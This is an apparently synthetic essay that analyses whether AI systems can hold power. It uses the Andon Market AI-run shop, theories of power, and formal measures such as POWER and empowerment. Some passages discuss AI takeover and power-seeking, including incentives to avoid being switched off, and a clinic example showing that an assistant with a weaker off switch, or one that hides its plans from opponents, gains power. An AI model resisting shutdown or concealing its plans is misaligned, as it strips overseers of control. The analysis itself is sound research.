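# Can AI systems have power? The steering definition and non-human actors

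## Power, actors and the question about AI

Power, in its broadest sense, is the ability to bring things about. Social and political theorists study who has it, over whom and on what terms, and they mostly consider people and groups of people, such as companies and states. AI systems now place orders, hire staff and draw up plans on behalf of companies, so they might have power too. Here, "actor" means anything that might have power, whether a person, a group, a company, a state or an AI system. Whether an AI system does have power depends partly on what such systems do and partly on what power is.

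### Andon Market

In April 2026 a boutique called Andon Market opened in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. Andon Labs, an AI startup, had signed a three-year lease and then put Luna, an AI agent, in charge of the shop. Luna received $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The trade site blooloop, drawing on the company's own account, reported that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and decided to hire human staff. Luna posted the job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. It also found painters and contractors through Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that relayed Bloomberg's reporting.

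The results were mixed. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the weekend peak. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) adds in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder.

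As of 2026, an AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal, chooses a step, carries it out through tools such as email, telephone or a payment account, and continues based on the result. A person may approve some steps or none. Andon Labs combines several agents in each of its businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

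Some descriptions of Andon Market put its AI agent, Luna, in charge. The shop's website presents it as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique and is signed "Luna, Owner". In Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of zero human "decision-makers" in such businesses. But according to Fortune, Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. bzh.life reports that the startup's human team handles personnel matters, including wages when Luna cancels a shift. Petersson also told KTVU that the founders would change the underlying model whenever a better one came out. Even Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's own voice, describes the lease and the employees as provided by Andon Labs.

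Barmann (2026) gives a more sceptical answer in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. He sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool for the startup. If he is right, a dismissal that makes the news serves Andon Labs whether or not it helps the shop, and Luna had no instruction to pursue the publicity that matters most to the company.

These answers are compatible because they concern different things. Luna chooses the candles, Andon Labs signs the contracts, and the founders can replace the system. Theorists have several accounts of power, and we need one to decide which of these facts are relevant to who has power and how much they have.

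### Power-to and power-over

The oldest division in the literature is between power-over, the ability to make other actors do or undergo things, and power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes whether or not anyone else has to give way. Luna's choice of stock is a case of power-to, if it is power at all, and the dismissal may be a case of power-over.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known definition of power-over. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Power therefore comes in degrees. An actor that gets its way only because nobody objects is a doubtful case, since the definition concerns what would happen if others resisted. The probability can rest on anything, including money, weapons, office and personal charm.

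Weber found the concept too wide for much of sociology, since almost any quality of a person can, in the right circumstances, let that person prevail. He therefore added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, which his translators rendered as "imperative control". He defined it as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a specific content. In his example, a large bank that is strong enough to push other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if the other banks carry out its managers' orders because they are orders, whatever their content.

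Luna's instructions to the staff look like commands of this kind, but it is less clear whose commands the staff are obeying. A shop assistant who follows the schedule may be deferring to Luna or to the company that pays the wages. Weber remarks that rulers and their officials often appear formally as the servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this does not disprove that they rule. By the same reasoning, neither the signature "Luna, Owner" nor the label "tool" settles whether Luna is in charge.

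For decades, later definitions followed Weber on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces them. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In 1974, Steven Lukes wrote that he, Dahl and Dahl's critics shared a conception on which A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Getting someone to do what is good for them would not count as power under Lukes's wording, whereas Dahl's requires only that A can change what B does.

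Thomas Hobbes took the power-to view, defining a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good. Hannah Arendt thought of power as an ability to act together with others and sharply distinguished it from force and violence. Hanna Pitkin appealed to the etymology of "power", which is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able".

Theorists disagree about how power-over and power-to fit together. Amy Allen, and Lukes in his later work, treat power-over as one kind of power-to, since imposing one's will on others is one of many things an actor may be able to do. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two are different concepts and a single account of both is a mistake. The choice affects what an observer would look for in Andon Market. Someone who counts only power-over will look at hiring, shifts and the dismissal, while someone who also counts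 power-to will include the budget, the prices and the choice of suppliers, and will probably conclude that Luna can do more.

All these definitions place power with particular actors. Another tradition places it in social systems, which distribute abilities unequally and so structure what each actor can do. Iris Marion Young went further and denied that power is something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. In her view, it exists only in ongoing relations, and a modern industrial society can have domination without power being concentrated in a few hands. Anyone who asks how much power an AI system has, or how concentrated power has become, is using an actor-based definition. That choice is defensible if, as Mark Haugaard has argued, theorists should choose a conception of power that suits their task, since the task here is to find out which actors can determine what happens.

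### Having power, using it and seeking it

An actor can have power without using it. Peter Morriss and Lukes, in his later work, treat power as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Lukes calls it a potentiality "that may never be actualized". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he had changed his mind, since in 1974 he objected that defining power as an ability hides the conflict involved in exercising it over people. Young, following Michel Foucault, also held that power exists only in action.

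On the dispositional view, the dismissal of an employee in August was evidence of whatever ability Luna had to dismiss people, and that ability may well have existed in the weeks before. Likewise, the founders have the ability to replace Luna's model even on days when nobody touches the system. A list of the decisions an AI system has made therefore gives an incomplete picture of its power and of the power of the people around it, who may be leaving much of theirs unused.

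Seeking power is different again, and it is central to writing on AI risk. One of the fullest treatments is *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which uses "power" for roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money and computing capacity are clear examples, and this notion is closer to Hobbes's "present means" than to Weber's probability of prevailing. Carlsmith hypothesizes that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents, if they plan in the right way, will by default have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. By this reasoning, an agent whose only aim is to make a shop profitable would have some use for a larger budget and for not being switched off.

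An AI system might seek power and fail to get it, or control a great deal because people handed it over, without trying to get more. Carlsmith worries much less about the second kind of system. It can do harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. This is a judgement about which systems are most dangerous, and it leaves open how much power a system may hold without having sought it.

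### Why it matters which actors count

Two bodies of writing on AI and power have developed in parallel, and they give AI systems different roles. The first is about concentration of power, a state in which few actors hold most of the power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is about a small group of humans who use large AI workforces to gain control over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from Weber and defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. This definition doesn't restrict what kind of thing the actor can be. But in the paper's definition of extreme concentration, AI "enables" a single actor or small group to disempower the majority, so AI appears as the means and someone else as the holder of power.

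The second body of writing is about AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves end up in control. Carlsmith considers the danger that humans lose control of AI systems, which then permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* covers the same danger. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as "human" actors because people are central parts of them, though he adds that this need not make them harmless. A company staffed almost entirely by AI systems would be hard to classify on this basis.

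The division between the two literatures is partly one of convenience, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. In a note to its profile on power concentration, it says that AI systems could also concentrate power for themselves, either by seeking it or through gradual drift. It adds that many scenarios will involve both humans and AI systems gaining power, with no clean distinction between the two. The profile covers only human holders of power because some of the dynamics are specific to humans and separate profiles cover the rest.

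Still, whether AI systems count as actors can change an assessment of how concentrated power is. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours points out that leaders who rely on a large human workforce need to persuade people that the work is at least acceptable. Stead and Hobbs similarly note that heads of state have so far depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Loyal AI systems could take over those roles. If the systems are only instruments, the officials' former power passes to the leader and becomes more concentrated. If the systems are themselves actors with power, some of it may have passed to them, and the leader may hold less than the organisation chart suggests, even though the number of humans in charge is the same.

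### The argument

The case for counting AI systems as holders of power has four steps and relies on the concept of steering. Steering means making an outcome more likely by aiming at it, so that a different aim would have made a different outcome more likely. It is robust to the degree that it would still succeed with other aims, in other circumstances or against other actors' responses.

1. Power is robust steering. An actor has power to the extent that it can steer outcomes robustly.
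2. Any goal-directed system can steer. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour would change so as to keep reaching a goal when its actions had different effects.
3. Some AI systems are goal-directed and steer robustly.
4. So those AI systems have power, and an assessment of how concentrated power is remains incomplete if it omits them.

The first step is a definition of power that keeps Weber's interest in resistance but drops his requirement of a social relationship, so that it covers power-to as well as power-over. The second is a claim about what goal-directedness involves, and it applies to companies and animals as much as to software. The third step is the first to use evidence about actual systems. For Luna, that evidence would include whether the shop's stock and prices would have been different if Andon Labs had set a different goal, and whether Luna could have carried on if a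 supplier, an employee or the founders had tried to stop it. The fourth step draws the conclusion and adds the premise that an assessment of power concentration is meant to cover every kind of actor that has power.

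## Power as robust steering: the definition and its parts

The case for counting AI systems as holders of power depends on a clear definition of power. Under the steering definition, an actor has power to the extent that outcomes would follow its aims, whatever those aims were, and even if circumstances changed or others resisted.

This working definition combines ideas from several sources. The central idea comes from political philosophy. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes the core of an agent's power as the capacity to obtain what one might want. The clause about resistance comes from Weber. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, add the idea that a powerful actor's plans still work when something unexpected happens. They wanted to know what kind of power an advanced AI system would seek, though many of their examples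 concern travellers, chess players and investors.

### Outcomes, aims and the steering margin

An outcome is one item on a list of ways things could turn out, exactly one of which must happen. Power is always relative to such a list. A surgeon may have a great deal of power over whether a patient recovers and none over whether a bill passes.

An aim is whatever in the actor picks out one of those outcomes as the one to bring about. In a person it is usually a desire or an intention. In a company it may be a target the board has adopted, and in an AI system it may be an instruction or a disposition produced by training. Whether a particular system has aims is a separate question. The definition requires only that the actor could have had a different aim, so that an observer can compare what would have happened under each.

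The steering margin measures how much more likely an outcome becomes when an actor aims at it:

steering margin = P(outcome, if the actor aims at it) − P(outcome, if the actor has no aim)

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing when a lobbyist takes no interest in it and a 70% chance when she wants it to pass. Her margin for passage is 0.2. She is steering the vote only if the bill also becomes more likely to fail when she wants it to fail. If any attention from her helps the bill, even when she is trying to defeat it, she affects the vote without steering it.

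The subtraction stops actors from getting credit for what would have happened anyway. Abizadeh's test for whether an agent has power over a possible outcome is "If the agent were to favor the outcome, would it obtain?" Taken alone, this test would give anyone who favours the sunrise power over it. Abizadeh adds further conditions for the active use of power, chiefly that the agent's intentional actions bring about the outcome and that the agent's favouring it explains those actions. The steering definition excludes the sunrise more simply. The sun is equally likely to rise whether or not anyone aims at that outcome, so the margin is zero.

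If every aim on the list counts equally, the average margin equals the actor's average rate of success minus 1/*n*, because the probabilities of the *n* outcomes add up to 1 when the actor has no aim. An actor that always got its way among three outcomes would have an average margin of 2/3, however likely each outcome was to begin with. With ten outcomes, its average margin would be 9/10. A margin therefore means little unless we know how finely the possibilities are divided, and two actors can be compared only on the same list.

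### How things could have been different

A single margin describes only one situation. Power requires that the steering would also succeed in other situations, where the actor's aims, the circumstances or other actors' behavior may differ.

The definition includes aims an agent doesn't actually have, because looking only at actual aims can miss some of the agent's power. John Stuart Mill's marriage is an example. Mill deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Abizadeh argues that Mill still had this power, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to, and that he could not give it up unless the law changed.

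To illustrate how power depends on circumstances, Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people taking a bus to the airport. One has the money for a taxi if the bus breaks down, and the other doesn't. Both do equally well as long as the bus runs, so they differ in power only in what would happen if it stopped. A chess player who takes control of the centre early is in a similar position to the traveller with taxi money, because she can still win after many different replies that she can't foresee. Levinstein and Rushing call this goal robust power, which is the power to achieve a fixed aim under varying circumstances. They contrast it with goal agnostic power, for which the aim varies as well. The steering definition includes both kinds of variation.

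Other actors' responses are also part of the circumstances, but they deserve separate treatment because opponents, unlike a broken bus, adapt. A rival who sees the traveller hail a taxi can block the road. This makes opposition hard to model. One mathematical measure, POWER, is roughly the "ability to achieve a wide variety of goals", and *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* addressed the lack of a version for several interacting agents.

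### The committee, the assistant and the river

In an invented example, a region will build one clinic, in its eastern, central or western valley. If nobody steers the decision, each valley has a 1/3 probability of getting the clinic.

Suppose a committee of residents wants to decide where the clinic goes. Whichever valley it picks, the clinic goes there with probability 0.90 if nobody objects and 0.60 if organised opponents fight the choice. Now suppose an AI assistant handles the planning instead. Whichever valley it picks, the clinic goes there with probability 0.95 if nobody objects. If anyone objects, they switch the assistant off, and the probability for each valley returns to 1/3.

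| | Success, unopposed | Success, opposed | Margin, unopposed | Margin, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| AI assistant | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0 |

Which of them has more power depends on how likely opposition is. If *q* is the probability of opposition, the committee's average margin is 0.57(1 − *q*) + 0.27*q*, and the assistant's is 0.62(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is about 0.16. The assistant has a slight lead when *q* is lower than that. As *q* rises past 0.16, the committee takes an increasingly large lead, because the assistant's margin falls towards zero while the committee's never drops below 0.27.

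Making the assistant better at its job changes this far less than weakening its off switch would. An assistant that never failed when unopposed would have a margin of 0.67, and the committee would still overtake it once the chance of opposition passed about 27%. If attempts to switch off the original assistant worked only half the time, it would get its way in about 64% of the opposed cases, for a margin of 0.31. It would then stay ahead of the committee whether or not anyone objected. As the example stands, though, the assistant has only permitted power, meaning steering that lasts only as long as another actor chooses not to stop it.

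A river also runs through the region, and every spring it floods the eastern valley. The flooding ruins crops and determines where people can build, which is a larger effect than most committees have had. But nothing in the river could change to send the water west *because* west was the goal. The eastern valley floods with probability 1 whatever aim we assign to the river, and also if we assign none, so all the river's margins are zero.

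The river also shows why the baseline in the margin is an actor without an aim rather than the absence of the actor. For the clinic, both baselines give each valley a probability of 1/3, but for the flood they give different results. Without the river, the valley would stay dry, so a comparison with its absence would make the river the most powerful thing in the region.

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes larger forces in a similar way. Physics gave rise to biological evolution, and evolution to human culture, without any foresight of where these would lead. Such forces have shaped almost everything, but they have no power on the steering definition. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that humanity as a whole cannot yet coordinate well enough to choose its path fully, but is not completely blind. If so, humanity affects its long-term future much more than it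 steers it.

### Influence and luck

If influence means making a difference to what happens, intentionally or not, the river has a lot of influence. So do people whose actions have results they didn't intend. Abizadeh borrows an example from Peter Morriss in which a man takes out his wallet to give alms and someone who sees it robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power over the robber. If he had been an undercover police officer trying to catch a known mugger, the same action would have been an exercise of power, because he would have intended the mugging to happen. Morriss and Abizadeh use "affect" for what the almsgiver does and "effect" for what the officer does.

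The assistant in the example could also have influence of the first kind. Suppose it always lists the valleys alphabetically, and tired officials tend to favour whichever comes first. The central valley would do slightly better than the others, though nobody, including the assistant, would have steered the clinic there. The distinction affects what someone in the western valley should do about the bias, even if it may not console them, because changing the order of the list would help and changing the assistant's goal would not.

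Luck is the opposite case, in which an actor gets what it wants without making the difference. A resident of the eastern valley who hopes the clinic will be built there has a one in three chance of getting her wish. Her luck could even be reliable. If the eastern valley has the only paved road and would get the clinic nine times out of ten whatever she did, her margin is still zero. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this kind of advantage "systematic luck" and, like Brian Barry before him, insisted on distinguishing it from power.

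Abizadeh thinks they draw the line in the wrong place. His best example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it without being told. When they kill a police officer who was building a case against him, he may not know the officer existed. He has done nothing, but it would be odd to say he merely got lucky, since most gangsters would envy him for not having to give orders. Abizadeh uses the term "elicitory power" for power that works without the agent's intentional actions.

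The steering definition supports Abizadeh's view here, if "aiming" includes having a settled goal as well as acting on it. If the godfather's goals had been different, his men would have acted differently, whereas the resident of the eastern valley could change her mind about the clinic every day without affecting its location. The two differ in whether the outcome would have changed with their aims, regardless of how much effort either makes.

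Another of Abizadeh's cases is less clear on this test. A government keeps corporate taxes low because it knows the owner of a giant corporation would otherwise move the business elsewhere. Abizadeh counts this as elicitory power too. But the government infers what the owner wants from the incentives all such corporations have. If this particular owner came to favour higher taxes, and the government kept inferring his wishes from his position, taxes would stay low. His power over the tax rate would be smaller than it looks, and part of what looked like power would be systematic luck. If he could tell the government that he had changed his mind, he would have most of the power he appears to have.

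Considering a range of circumstances also helps with cases where someone has a backup they don't need. A farmer has a machine that can make rain on dry days but cannot prevent it on wet ones. She needs rain today and would use the machine if necessary, but it rains naturally, so she leaves it idle. Her margin for rain today is zero, the same as that of a neighbour without a machine. Abizadeh says she still has the power to ensure rain. The steering definition gives the same result once the range includes dry days, because on those days she would get rain when her neighbour wouldn't.

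The same reasoning applies to actors who succeed together. In another of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car off a cliff, though any two could have done it. No single push decided the outcome, so no individual assassin has power under a definition like Dahl's, which requires that B would otherwise have acted differently. Yet each would have been decisive if one of the others had been absent. If the other two each take part independently with probability 1/2, exactly one of them takes part half the time, so the third assassin's margin is 0.5. Members of a committee that votes by majority are often in the same position.

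### Resources and intelligence

Many lists of powerful actors are really lists of actors with many resources. Levinstein and Rushing define resource control power as the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. By this standard, the president of the United States has more power than anyone else. But being president hinders someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press, and money does little for someone who wants to become a monk. Resources are causes of steering, and how much they help depends on the actor's aim and on everything else the actor has. For example, a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if its owner can drive.

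*Three Notions of Power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the point with smallpox. King Louis XV of France died of the disease in 1774 despite his authority and wealth. That same year, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, infected his wife and children with the much milder cowpox because he knew that milkmaids who had caught it did not get smallpox. Jesty could steer one outcome that the king could not. The king could not buy reliable immunity because nobody was selling it, and giving orders would not have helped.

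The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political ones. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026), a LessWrong post that adopts his scheme, describes them as convertible into one another but surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. An official post is also only a resource, and a person can hold one without having any power. *Causal Power*, a Substack post, breaks the assurance that "humans remain in the loop" of an automated decision into claims that someone could check: a human has a place in the chain of decisions, receives the necessary information, has time to act and has the authority to refuse, and the refusal has consequences. If refusing has no consequences, the person's steering margin is zero even when every other condition is met.

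*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The remark is very nearly true by definition if power is robust steering, because an actor with more of it succeeds at more aims in more situations, but if power is money or computing capacity, the remark is an empirical claim that will hold for some objectives and fail for others. Arguments that AI systems will seek power can shift from the first meaning to the second. Levinstein and Rushing think the case for AI takeover often does this. They argue that a capable system with a distant goal would have reason to keep its plans robust, but that whether this requires seizing things people need depends on the goal and on the system's other abilities.

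Intelligence is also distinct from power, though the two are easy to confuse because intelligence often leads to power by turning aims into suitable actions. An actor's power depends on what would happen if it aimed at an outcome, given what it knows and how well it can plan, and not on what the best possible sequence of actions would achieve. For example, almost anyone could physically enter the ten-digit combination that opens a safe, but someone who does not know the combination cannot steer the safe open.

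Abizadeh describes a case, modelled on the Roman comic playwright Plautus, in which only knowledge changes. A household god has arranged matters so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he treats him well, and vice versa. At first the master's margins are negative, because aiming at an outcome makes it less likely. Then he works this out and starts trying to do the opposite of what he wants. His margins become positive, although he has gained no money, strength or authority. Levinstein and Rushing list the planning skills that robust power-seeking requires of an AI system, and these also concern knowledge and reasoning. The system must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge how its plans could fail, reason back from the goal to what must be true first, and break those conditions into smaller ones.

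But a planner also needs some way to act on its plans. In the clinic example, even a flawless assistant had less power than a fallible committee once opposition was likely enough, because its reasoning stopped when someone switched it off. A more intelligent assistant, however, might foresee the objections and choose a plan that nobody noticed until the clinic was built, so opponents who could have stopped it would not try. Its intelligence would then have made it more robust to opposition, and the figures in the "opposed" column would need revising.

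### Who chooses the range?

The weakest part of the definition is the phrase "whatever those aims were and even if circumstances changed or others resisted". It does not specify which aims, which changes or how much resistance. In the example, there is no answer to whether the committee or the assistant has more power until someone decides how likely opposition is, and two careful observers could decide differently.

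Using the real probabilities works fairly well for the weather and for buses, but badly for aims. If only the aims that an actor is likely to have count, Mill's power over his wife almost disappears, although the law has not changed, and an assistant that only ever wants what its owners approve of looks as if it could never be stopped. The real probability of opposition is also a poor guide, because it depends partly on power. Few people resist a ruler they expect to crush them, so weighting cases by how often they occur would almost ignore what happens when someone does resist.

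Giving every possibility equal weight also fails, because there is no neutral way to count possibilities. With two cases, "opposed" and "unopposed", each gets half the weight, and the committee leads the assistant by about 0.11. Splitting opposition into lawsuits, protests and boycotts, with the same success rates as before, gives opposition three quarters of the weight and raises the committee's lead to about 0.19, though nothing in the region has changed. If the range includes every conceivable opponent, no actor is powerful, because an army could defeat the committee and a larger army could defeat that army.

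Levinstein and Rushing openly accept part of this. In their account, goal agnostic power depends on the observer's probabilities for what an agent wants, so it is relative to the observer's knowledge as well as the agent's abilities. Two people could agree about everything an AI system would do under each possible goal and still disagree about how much power it has. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn the choices into adjustable parameters of a formula for human power. According to Heitzig's abstract for a GSAI Seminar talk (2025), their measure covers a wide variety of possible goals, gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk, and allows for people's limited rationality and for social norms. Making the choices visible is an improvement, but someone still has to set the parameters.

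Anyone estimating power must also specify what other actors would know about the changed aims. Suppose the assistant had aimed for the western valley when everyone expected the eastern one. If the change had been public, opponents would probably have switched the assistant off, and its margin would have been zero. If nobody had noticed in time, its margin would have been 0.62. The phrase "if its aims had been different" covers both cases.

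Some comparisons need no weights. If one actor's margin is at least as high as another's in every situation considered, and higher in some, the first actor has more power however likely each situation is. By this test, the committee has more power than the river, and the assistant whose off switch works only half the time has more power than the committee. The original assistant and the committee can't be ranked this way, since each has the higher margin in one situation. The definition therefore yields only a partial ranking. *Three Notions of Power* reaches a similar view for a different reason, arguing that the ability to get what one wants has no single scale, because being able to prevent smallpox does not convert into being able to prove a theorem. Even a ranking without weights depends on which situations are included. If a power cut is added, for example, the assistant with the unreliable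 switch may no longer rank above the committee.

The purpose of the estimate can narrow the choice of range. Abizadeh names several uses for judgements about power, such as finding out whom it would be useful to influence, assigning blame and evaluating how a society distributes power. A person who wants the clinic in the eastern valley needs to know who could put it there under present conditions, so the assistant's 0.95 is probably the relevant figure. For blame, the range should stay close to what the actor could have known and done at the time. Someone worried about concentration of power needs a much wider range. It has to include serious opposition, because part of the worry is that nobody could stop the actor. It also has to include other aims, because otherwise a ruler would seem harmless as long as he was kind. It is harder to say whether the range should include the other possible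 aims of an obedient AI system, since someone else chooses that system's aims.

Purpose does not fix the range completely, so an interested party could still choose one that suits it. A company could call its AI system powerless because a determined government would shut it down, while judging its competitors only under conditions where nobody opposes them. Using the same range for every actor in a comparison prevents this, but someone could still choose a range that makes every actor look good.

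Other accounts of power have the same problem, so it is not a serious objection to the steering definition. Weber's definition, for example, does not specify how much resistance an actor must be able to overcome. Descriptions of ordinary dispositions have the same gap. People call a wine glass fragile and a steel beam sturdy with ordinary knocks in mind, and they are not wrong just because a hydraulic press could crush the beam. Observers disagree more about what counts as ordinary opposition to an actor, so a statement that one actor has more power than another is incomplete unless it specifies the opposition. "The assistant has more power than the committee if the chance of opposition is below 16%" is complete, and people who disagree about how likely opposition is can still accept it.

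## Formal measures of an agent's power

The steering definition leaves open which aims and circumstances count and how much weight each gets. Several researchers have fixed those choices in formulas, so that anyone who accepts the same model of a situation calculates the same amount of power. Their purposes ranged from predicting whether AI systems would seek power to designing AI systems that preserve people's power.

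### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with a Markov decision process. In this kind of model, an agent is always in one of a finite number of states, picks an action, and moves to another state with a known probability. A goal takes the form of a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. Their measure is:

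POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*R*, *s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*R*, *s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it pursued *R* perfectly. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. E takes the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. POWER therefore measures how well the agent would do, on average, at a goal picked at random.

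Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that cannot leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, it has 3/4.

For the clinic, the simplest reward functions assign 1 to one valley and 0 to the others, with each valley equally likely to be the goal. POWER is then the average rate of success, and the average steering margin is POWER minus 1/3, so the two measures rank the AI assistant and the committee the same way. The assistant has more POWER when the chance of opposition is below about 16%, and the committee has more when it is above that.

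POWER captures the part of the steering definition that concerns different aims, but it captures robustness less well because it averages over circumstances. Suppose one actor gets its way 60% of the time, whoever opposes it. Another always gets its way when unopposed and never when opposed, and it meets opposition 40% of the time. Both have a POWER of 0.60, but only the second can be stopped by anyone who objects.

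### Reachable lotteries

Christian Tarsney, who wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids averaging over goals. He describes an agent's position as a decision tree, whose branches are choices and chance events. Each strategy for the tree produces a probability distribution over final outcomes, which he calls a lottery. If *L*(*t*) is the set of lotteries that an agent can bring about in tree *t*, his simplest relation is:

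*t*₁ gives at least as much power as *t*₂ if *L*(*t*₂) ⊆ *L*(*t*₁)

One position gives an agent at least as much power as another if, from the first, the agent could bring about every lottery available in the second. It gives strictly more if it also offers a lottery that the second lacks.

Each lottery over which valley gets the clinic is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each valley and whose centre stands for equal chances. In this example, when a plan fails, the other two valleys are equally likely to get the clinic. If nobody objects, the committee can reach every point in a smaller triangle around the centre. The assistant's triangle is slightly larger and contains the committee's, so the assistant has more power. As opposition becomes more likely, the assistant's triangle shrinks faster than the committee's, and the two coincide at the same 16% chance of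 opposition. If opposition is certain, the assistant can reach only the centre, which lies inside the committee's triangle, so the committee has more power.

Tarsney also defines a stricter relation, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, as the assistant's set does when nobody objects. He then loosens both relations by allowing outcomes to be relabelled before the sets are compared. An official who can send the clinic either east or to the centre would then count as more powerful than one who can only send it west, even though they have no options in common.

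Many pairs of positions remain unranked under all these relations. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, one official can veto one of three valleys, leaving the other two with equal chances of getting the clinic. Another official can favour a valley, giving it a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Someone who would accept any valley except the eastern one is better off with the veto, which guarantees her an acceptable result, whereas favouring a valley gives her only a 4/5 chance of one. But if she would accept only the eastern valley, she is better off favouring it, because that gives her a 3/5 chance of getting it instead of the 1/2 she would have with a veto.

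Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that we cannot use any complete ranking by power to predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. We would need to know whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

POWER ranks the two officials, but the order depends on the distribution of goals. If the valleys' rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the veto gives slightly more POWER (0.625 against 0.60). If each goal is to put the clinic in one particular valley, favouring gives more (0.60 against 0.50). The steering margin's ranking also depends on which aims are listed, since these could include keeping the clinic out of a valley as well as putting it there.

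Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. A distribution that rewards only being in a dead end gives the dead end the highest possible POWER. They therefore consider every way of rearranging a distribution's rewards among the states. If one state offers all the options of another and more, ignoring the states' names, it has more POWER than the other under at least as many rearrangements as it has less. This supports statements such as "being alive usually gives more power than being dead", but it doesn't settle the case of the two officials.

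### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't use goals at all. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to later states, much as engineers measure how much information a telephone line can carry:

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*I*(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information between the action *A* and the later state *S*′, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment* (2013) that the maximum measures only potential influence. The agent need never choose its actions in the way that produces it.

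An agent whose actions change nothing has an empowerment of zero bits, and one with perfect control over *N* distinguishable states has log₂ *N* bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. A free choice among three valleys therefore gives an agent log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The committee has only about 1.02 bits even when nobody objects, because its plans sometimes fail. The assistant has zero bits once someone switches it off.

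Empowerment measures how much outcomes depend on what the agent does, so luck doesn't increase it. A resident whose valley was certain to get the clinic anyway has an empowerment of zero. But empowerment doesn't measure whether the agent can get what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how much empowerment and the ability to get what one wants can differ.

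In one example, a person has three moves and four possible goals, and a robot controls which of her actions work. The robot could let her flip any of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, while blocking all four goals. Or it could freeze the switches and let her reach whichever goal she likes with certainty. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the goals, so a robot designed to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches and block her goals.

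A modeller could leave such switches out of the calculation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. But someone must decide which parts matter, and that brings goals back into the calculation.

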